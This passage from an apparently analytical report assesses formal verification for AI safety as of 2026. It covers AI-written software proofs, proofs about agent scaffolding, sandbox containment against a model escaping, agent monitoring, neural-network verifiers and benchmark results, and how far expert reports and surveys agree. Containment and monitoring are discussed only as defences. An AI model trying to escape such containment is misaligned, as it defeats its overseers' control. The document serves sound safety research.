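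Smaller groups have had similar success. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers the whole behaviour of a Linux process running a program compiled for x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. Experts guided the AI models on that project. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal-methods specialist describes using consumer AI subscriptions to build a machine-verified system in five weeks, from the application down to the chip design. The specialist does not claim that others could repeat this.

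Most of this evidence is about code that people wrote, often without planning to prove it correct, whereas the 2026 Consensus lists code that AI writes. AI-written code should be easier to prove correct, because an AI can choose a design that suits the proof and write the code and proof together, as in the five-week project. In the Anthropic project, Claude also generated an interpreter for part of Python and used a verification tool on it.

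The 2026 Consensus describes quantitative verification, which includes formal proofs, as neither common nor practical for frontier AI systems. It is now practical for much of the code that such systems write or run on, but it is probably still uncommon, since a few large demonstrations are far from routine use.

### What cheap proofs leave undone

All of these successes began with a statement that somebody could write down. The extreme case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line and has been clear since about 1637. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean and prove 29,500 intermediate theorems. "Never crashes" is nearly as easy to state, because it means the same for every library. The security of a messaging protocol takes more work to define, but cryptographers had already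 done much of it.

Nobody has a comparable statement for "this program does what the customer wanted". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a developer at Anthropic who asked Claude to formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not show that the code is correct, because the AI also wrote the formal model and specification. If the AI misunderstood what the software is for, the code, specification and proof can all contain the same mistake.

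What a proof covers also matters in practice. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test that ran a program verified in Lean 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the application code, but it found two bugs in places that the proof did not cover. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but gains little confidence from hearing that someone has verified their system.

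Making proofs easier to produce therefore makes a specification far more useful, but someone still has to write the specification. In AI safety, this helps more with properties such as memory safety and access control, which are easier to specify than "harmless".

### The software around a model

Scaffolding gives a model its tools and memory and decides which of its actions go ahead. Suppose a customer-service agent may refund up to €100 without asking a person. The code that enforces the limit may be only a few lines long, and the statement to prove is:

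*For every output y that the model could produce, the software pays no refund above €100 unless a person has approved it.*

The proof treats y as arbitrary data, just as the library proofs treat 64 MB of input, so it holds whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion, and even if its outputs are adversarial. This is a real guarantee about a system that contains a frontier model, and the 2026 results on software suggest that it is now practical for developers to prove many like it.

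Writing a rule formally is harder when the rule covers a whole task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that translations of ordinary language into formal rules usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. For example, a translator might turn "send customer data only with approval" into a rule that requires approval at some point. An agent could then send the data on Monday and get approval on Tuesday, and a verifier would correctly report that the agent had followed the formal rule.

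The survey rates the monitoring of agents while they work as the most mature approach and the only one in production use. But monitoring's guarantees cover only the next step or a short sequence of steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the agents finish their tasks safely. For example, an agent changing a traveller's flight might cancel the old ticket, and a monitor might then rightly block an irregular payment for the new one, leaving the traveller with no ticket.

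According to the survey, no current approach can do all five of these things at once: avoid false assurances, prove every true property, scale, stay faithful to what the rules mean in the world, and work with a useful agent. The refund limit works because it barely depends on the agent's plan.

### Containment

A proof about containment can also cover every possible output of the model. For example, it could show that nothing running inside a sandbox can write to a file or open a network connection outside it. A kernel such as seL4 is a good foundation, since it controls which memory and devices each program can use.

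Most AI systems run on much larger software, though. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a complete proof would need over 900 million lines, which no longer sounds absurd because it is only about five times what Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. A developer could also leave out most of the kernel, because much of it drives hardware that a data centre does not have. The specification is probably harder, as nobody has written a full one for Linux. A sandbox also depends on hardware that may leak information in ways the specification does not cover.

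None of the 2026 projects described above verified the containment of a frontier model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification as its ninth most important priority. It recommends formal verification for the infrastructure companies use to train, study and deploy models, and predicts that this will secure substantial parts of that infrastructure but not eliminate all risks.

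Even a perfect sandbox must let output through if the model is to be useful, and the proof doesn't cover what people do with that output. A verified sandbox is still among the most valuable assurances that might now be within reach, because it guards against a model trying to escape through software without requiring anyone to understand the model.

### How a neural-network verifier works

A verifier has to work through a network's arithmetic to prove something about the model itself. For example, a very small network might take a single input, x, between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the final score is 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. The aim is to prove that the score is always above zero.

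The simplest method bounds each layer in turn. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1, or −0.5. The statement is true, but the proof fails because the calculation allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, when in fact one of them is always 0.

The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is x, so the score is at least 0.5. If x is below 0, the same is true with the neurons swapped. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

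Better tools track how the neurons depend on the input. Here, h₁ never exceeds the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ never exceeds (1 − x)/2. The lines add up to 1, so the score is at least 0.5 and no split is necessary. The most successful verifiers use such lines, which graphics processors can calculate quickly, and split wherever the lines are too loose.

One reason proofs take more computation as networks grow is that the number of cases can multiply. A neuron of this kind is either off (its output is 0) or on, and a proof may have to treat these cases separately for each neuron that could be either within the range. With 20 such neurons there are up to about a million combinations, and with 300 there are up to about 2 × 10^90. Good tools rule out most combinations in large groups, but no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network.

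The bounds also get looser with each layer. If each layer widened them by another 20%, they would be about 9 times too wide after 12 layers and about 80 million times too wide after 100. The verifier would then have to split the problem into many more cases to prove anything.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are especially hard for proof methods to handle. They multiply neurons' outputs together and pass the results through exponentials, so fixing which neurons are on does not make the calculation linear.

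### What the verifiers can do in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading tools. Thirteen tools competed, and the main track had 3,373 problems. For each problem, a tool had a limited time to prove that a network has a given property for a whole range of inputs, or to find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182.

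The problems vary greatly in size, as these examples from the main track show:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around a sentence's known rewordings | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys set rules over a range of flight states | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 | 200 |
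| Generator of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | The car in the image appears at about the requested distance | 21 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values | 18 |

The 94% is weak evidence about large networks, though it is impressive. Almost a third of the problems involve the sentence classifiers, which are tiny. The competing teams also vote on which sets of problems count in the main track, and the proposers often choose problems that are hard but not hopeless. The maximum network size has not grown since 2022. The image generators are large too, but only five numbers vary at their input, so the range of inputs is much easier to cover.

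The vision transformers are the closest in design to a frontier model. They have two or three layers, and their developers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. They label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as these transformers.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network in the competition labels 83.5% of ordinary small photographs correctly, and a verifier can certify a correct and stable answer for 66% when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures fall to 57% and 35%. Across six networks of this kind, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of those for one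 network.

Another set of problems shows that the difficulty of verifying a network does not depend only on what the network does. Researchers rewrote some networks to compute exactly the same function with more neurons that could be on or off, which made the proofs harder to find. This also offers some hope, because a developer may be able to make a network easier to verify without changing what it does.

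The results also fall short of the standard that Rocq and Lean set for software. When a tool reports that a property holds, the competition doesn't yet require a proof that an independent checker could confirm, although the organisers want to require one eventually. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding can also make answers very close to the boundary unreliable.

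AI is speeding up work in this area too. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude to write the code for a verifier called Vibecheck in two months, and it came second, settling 3,108 problems. This shows that AI can quickly reproduce and combine the best existing methods, but not that those methods will scale to frontier models. Scaling them would require either tighter bounds for transformers or networks designed to be verified.

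One alternative is to accept a guarantee that is probabilistic rather than certain. The verifier NNV can calculate one by sampling a network's behaviour, which works on larger networks. But against an attacker who looks for unusual inputs, such a guarantee has much the same weakness as ordinary testing.

### Bounds for language models

The competition's sentence classifiers use a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network then sorts into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The proof covers the small network but not the language model, and it holds only within a box of numbers around the rewordings that the researchers generated. A new rewording may land outside the box.

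*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer, with bounds for the whole of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. The bounds concern whether GPT-2 still predicts the same next token (a word or piece of a word) out of 50,257 when the numbers that represent the text change by at most 0.002. Replacing a word typically changes those numbers by much more, so this range includes small numerical disturbances but hardly any different sentences.

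The method estimates how strongly the output reacts to changes and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 text samples at this distance. Raising the factor to 2 eliminated the false certificates the researchers had found, but reduced the certified share to 40%.

A safety factor chosen this way isn't a proof. With the factor at 2, the researchers found no false certificates in 150 checks on GPT-2 (50 samples at each of three distances). By the rule of three, even 150 independent checks could not exclude an error rate of 2%. The checks may also have missed an input that changes the prediction. The work is useful evidence about GPT-2's stability, but it does not give the kind of certainty that a Lean proof gives about Signal.

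GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is over a thousand times smaller than GPT-3. The certificates also cover only a single token, while an answer may contain hundreds, each of which depends on those before it. A stable answer can also still be harmful. So nothing published by December 2026 comes close to overturning the 2026 Consensus's verdict on the behaviour of frontier models.

Progress in software verification could still apply to models indirectly. The 2026 Consensus mentions turning some of the algorithms that networks learn into ordinary code, an approach Tegmark and Omohundro also propose. AI-written proofs would then apply to that code rather than to the network. Researchers would first have to convert a frontier model's abilities into code, which nobody has done, and then specify what the resulting program should do.

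## What the documents show about expert agreement

More than 100 people took part in each edition of the Singapore Consensus, and 75 experts contributed to the interim report. Participation does not imply agreement with everything in the texts. Contributors did not vote on each sentence, and some of the leading advocates of formal guarantees helped to produce both series.

### What a shared sentence can record

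Both editions of the Consensus contain almost the same sentence, which states that current models and methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Every contributor may believe this, or some may disagree but not have objected strongly enough to get it changed. The drafters may also just have considered it a fair summary of the research. A sentence that only lists formal verification as a research topic is even weaker evidence of agreement, since the topic may be there only because somebody proposed it.

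The Report is most safely read as the judgement of its drafters. Bengio, the chair, has ultimate responsibility for the interim report, but under its disclaimer the text does not represent his views or those of any individual writer, adviser or the governments that supported it. The 2026 Report softens this to "does not necessarily represent" and adds that the panel of national nominees gave only technical feedback. The 2026 Report therefore does not show what Geoffrey Hinton, one of its 24 senior advisers, thinks of formal verification.

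Contributors to the 2025 Consensus speak as individuals, so the OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff among them do not commit those companies to anything. The people named are conference participants who contributed to the process, and a participant may have commented closely on one section and skimmed the rest.

The Singapore Consensus aimed for broad agreement, but it also tried to include the research topics that people in universities, companies and civil society suggested. These aims can conflict when, for example, half the experts consider a suggested topic hopeless. Keeping such a topic is easier than cutting it, because the list has no fixed length or budget and an extra topic doesn't displace any others.

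Suppose only 3% of AI safety researchers want more work on formal guarantees. In a randomly chosen group of 100, the chance that at least one person supports the topic is:

*1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95*

If one proposal is enough to put a topic on the list, formal guarantees would almost certainly be included whether a few researchers supported them or 60% did. Their inclusion is even less informative about expert agreement because the Singapore conference was not a random sample of researchers, and supporters of guarantees sat on its planning committee.

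A factual verdict is better evidence of agreement, because people who think it false have a reason to object. If 20 contributors thought a verdict was false and each independently had a 10% chance of objecting, the chance that none would object is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The absence of a recorded objection is therefore some evidence of agreement, though it is weaker if few people read the passage closely or if the drafters received an objection and rejected it.

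### The people behind both series

Several people appear again and again in the lists of contributors:

| Person | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | Interim report | 2025 Consensus | 2026 Report | 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Author | Chair | Planning committee | Chair | Steering committee |
| Stuart Russell | Author | Senior adviser | Planning committee | Senior adviser | Steering committee |
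| Max Tegmark | Author | | Planning committee; writing coordinator | | Steering committee |
| David Dalrymple | Lead author | Senior adviser | Contributor | | |
| Sören Mindermann | | Scientific lead | Writing coordinator | Adviser to the chair | Lead writer |
| Stephen Casper | | Writing group | Writing coordinator | Writing group | Lead writer |

Three of the eight people who planned the 2025 Consensus had co-written the paper on guaranteed safe AI, and Tegmark was also one of the five writing coordinators. They could easily have gotten the topic included. The 2025 edition has a section called "Guaranteed safety by design". One of its three examples, turning what a network has learned into verified code, is the plan that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023.

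The 2026 steering committee kept all eight planners and added six people. Tegmark is not among that year's seven writing coordinators. Dalrymple is not among the contributors, but Tan Zhi Xuan, his co-author on the paper, is. A shorter passage on quantitative verification replaces the separate section on the subject.

Even together, these changes are weak evidence that experts lost interest in guarantees. Tegmark still helped to steer the edition, and a colleague from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit listed as his affiliation, became a writing coordinator. The writers also rearranged much of the rest of the document.

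The overlap makes the topic's place in the Consensus weaker evidence of expert agreement, but it makes the verdict on current methods more convincing. People seldom understate the success of their own research programme, and if Bengio, Russell or Tegmark had known of a working guarantee for a frontier model, they would have had both the motive and the opportunity to get it mentioned. Instead, they helped to steer two editions of the Consensus that say no such assurance is possible yet, and Bengio took responsibility for the same finding in the Report.

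However, supporters of formal guarantees could easily make this admission, because anyone who wants support for a research programme has to explain that the problem is still unsolved. They can read the sentence as "not yet, but more work may help". It would have been much harder for them to concede that proofs will never work on frontier models, or that the money would be better spent elsewhere, and the text contains neither concession. A sceptic can accept the same sentence as a polite way of saying no. Experts can therefore agree on the wording while holding opposite expectations about the future.

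The two series are also not independent, because they share some of their main writers as well as Bengio and Russell. Mindermann led the scientific work on the interim report and then helped write both editions of the Consensus, which draw on the Report. Casper worked on all four editions of the Report and the Consensus in the table, and also co-wrote the review by Anwar and colleagues that the interim report cites on quantitative guarantees.

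Because the Report and the Consensus share contributors, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to two. The overlap is not improper, since few people have the time and knowledge to summarise a whole field.

The 2026 Report had a useful outside check because its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio had kept private companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. A company with an unpublished way to guarantee its model's behaviour would have had a strong commercial reason to mention it, yet the finding that no such assurance exists remained after the companies' review.

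### What experts answered in private

A survey avoids some of these problems because people can answer without persuading a committee or offending a colleague. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) carried one out with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, and reported it in *Expert Survey*. Its purpose was to rank research directions, which they point out the Report and the Consensus do not try to do.

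They invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of relevant papers, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew from a list of 20, which O'Brien and colleagues had divided into 105 research areas. For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
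- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for each area's "promise". They ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both statements.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Ratings of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 |
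| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Security of model weights and keys | 31 | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |

The area closest to guaranteed safe AI ranks 45th. Its two example papers are by Dalrymple and colleagues and by Bengio, whose 2024 paper is on preventing harm from an agent. A separate area, "Formal verification of AI systems", which covers proofs that a model resists hostile inputs or meets other safety conditions, is not in the top 53.

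The respondents seemed to prefer testing and monitoring to proof. O'Brien and colleagues report the same pattern more generally, with practical evaluation ranked near the top and theoretical work near the bottom.

The exact ranks mean little, though. If one of the 12 people who rated verifiable architectures had answered "strongly agree" instead of "disagree" on tractability, the average would have risen from 3.33 to 3.58, and the area would have moved from 45th to 37th. The top area's perfect score for importance comes from only three people. Defences against jailbreaks, which are central to both series, rank below verifiable architectures based on four ratings.

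The averages are more informative. An importance score of 3.92 is just short of "agree", so the people who rated this area mostly accepted that verifiable AI would matter if it worked. But the statement assumes success, so even someone who thinks success is impossible could agree with it. The tractability score is only slightly above neutral. That may reflect doubt about the whole approach, or supporters' expectation that the work will take ten years and much more than $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may have disadvantaged long-term research.

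Supporters were probably also overrepresented among the 12 respondents, though the answers were anonymous, so nobody can check. The respondents had chosen to answer questions on "theoretical foundations and provable safety", and the survey recruited mainly by inviting each example paper's first author, which for this area would mean Dalrymple and Bengio. If supporters were overrepresented, the lukewarm score for tractability is rather discouraging for the programme.

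Some areas that the respondents considered more important also involve proofs. The description of weight security, for example, includes formally verifying how a company creates, stores and replaces its cryptographic keys. Four people rated that area, giving it an average of 4.5 for importance. An expert may well want proofs about the software that protects a model but expect little from proofs about the model itself. The large AI-written proofs about software came more than a year after the survey, so the survey's tractability scores may now be too low for that kind of work.

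### What companies publish

Counting papers is another way to find out what researchers consider worthwhile. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 61, according to IAPS's summary of the study. Safety by design had few or no papers, and they expected companies to have little more reason to publish on it in future. The same was true of two other categories, multi-agent safety and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them.

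This is decent evidence that leading companies published little work on guarantees, but much weaker evidence of what their researchers believed. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer methods that improve next year's product. Training with human feedback, for example, makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer, while a method that needs a new kind of AI system has no commercial benefit soon. Companies may also keep some safety research secret so that attackers cannot learn from it.

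The count is also uncertain. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), which links to the study, Arthur Conmy reports that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's papers on mechanistic interpretability, which is research into how a network computes its answers. If the study missed half of all papers at random, a company with two papers on safety by design would have had a one-in-four chance of appearing to have none.

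Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, note that Delaney and colleagues cover only research on safety before deployment. The count could therefore omit proofs about the software that monitors or contains a released system. Strauss and colleagues collected a far broader sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. But some of their Anthropic and OpenAI papers come from the collection by Delaney and colleagues, so their sample may have the same omissions.

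Much of the work on verifying neural networks takes place outside the leading AI companies, including at universities, as with the Stony Brook verifier. A count limited to three companies can therefore show that those companies neglect the field, but not that experts in general do.

### Immature, promising, urgent or worth funding

Experts agree that nobody can yet guarantee the behaviour of frontier models, and this agreement is about as solid as any in the field. Proponents of formal guarantees accept the claim, sceptics insist on it, and company reviewers had a chance to dispute it. One published counterexample would refute it, so readers do not have to rely on how many experts endorse it.

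There is no comparable agreement on how promising formal verification is. The 2026 Report says that experts disagree significantly about its prospects, and the survey's 12 answers don't help settle the question. The Consensus says that continued work on it "may help", but almost anyone could accept that about almost any method, so the wording is too weak to show agreement.

The 2026 Consensus offers slight evidence that experts do not consider proofs among the most urgent priorities. Its policy note lists what experts judge most urgent in seven areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control, and refers to the relevant sections, but not to the section on quantitative verification. The list includes one route to a guarantee, the use of non-agentic AI systems as guardrails for agents, which is the idea behind Bengio's Scientist AI. It does not include proofs about code, containment or models. The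 2026 Consensus also acknowledges in its conclusion that contributors disagree about how to order the research priorities.

Experts can be very worried about AI without favouring proofs. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 risks. According to MIT Sloan, the experts gave their judgements over several rounds and considered the years 2025 to 2030. Even with pragmatic measures to reduce harm, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

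These figures are a good reason to want something better than the pragmatic measures, but they do not show that the experts think formal guarantees would be better. A proof might reduce the risk of cyberattacks by removing flaws from software, but it is hard to see how one would prevent unemployment. The survey asked about risks, and someone who considers a risk urgent may prefer to use the available time for monitoring or regulation.

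The best use of extra funding depends on what others already pay for. Delaney and colleagues argue that safety by design may progress slowly without support from governments and others outside the companies. That is a sound argument for public funding if the approach is promising, but companies also neglect methods that do not work. The Report cannot recommend spending, and the Consensus calls for more investment in safety research in general. In the survey, the 12 people who rated verifiable architectures were, on average, only slightly more inclined to agree than disagree that $10 million would bring significant progress within two years.
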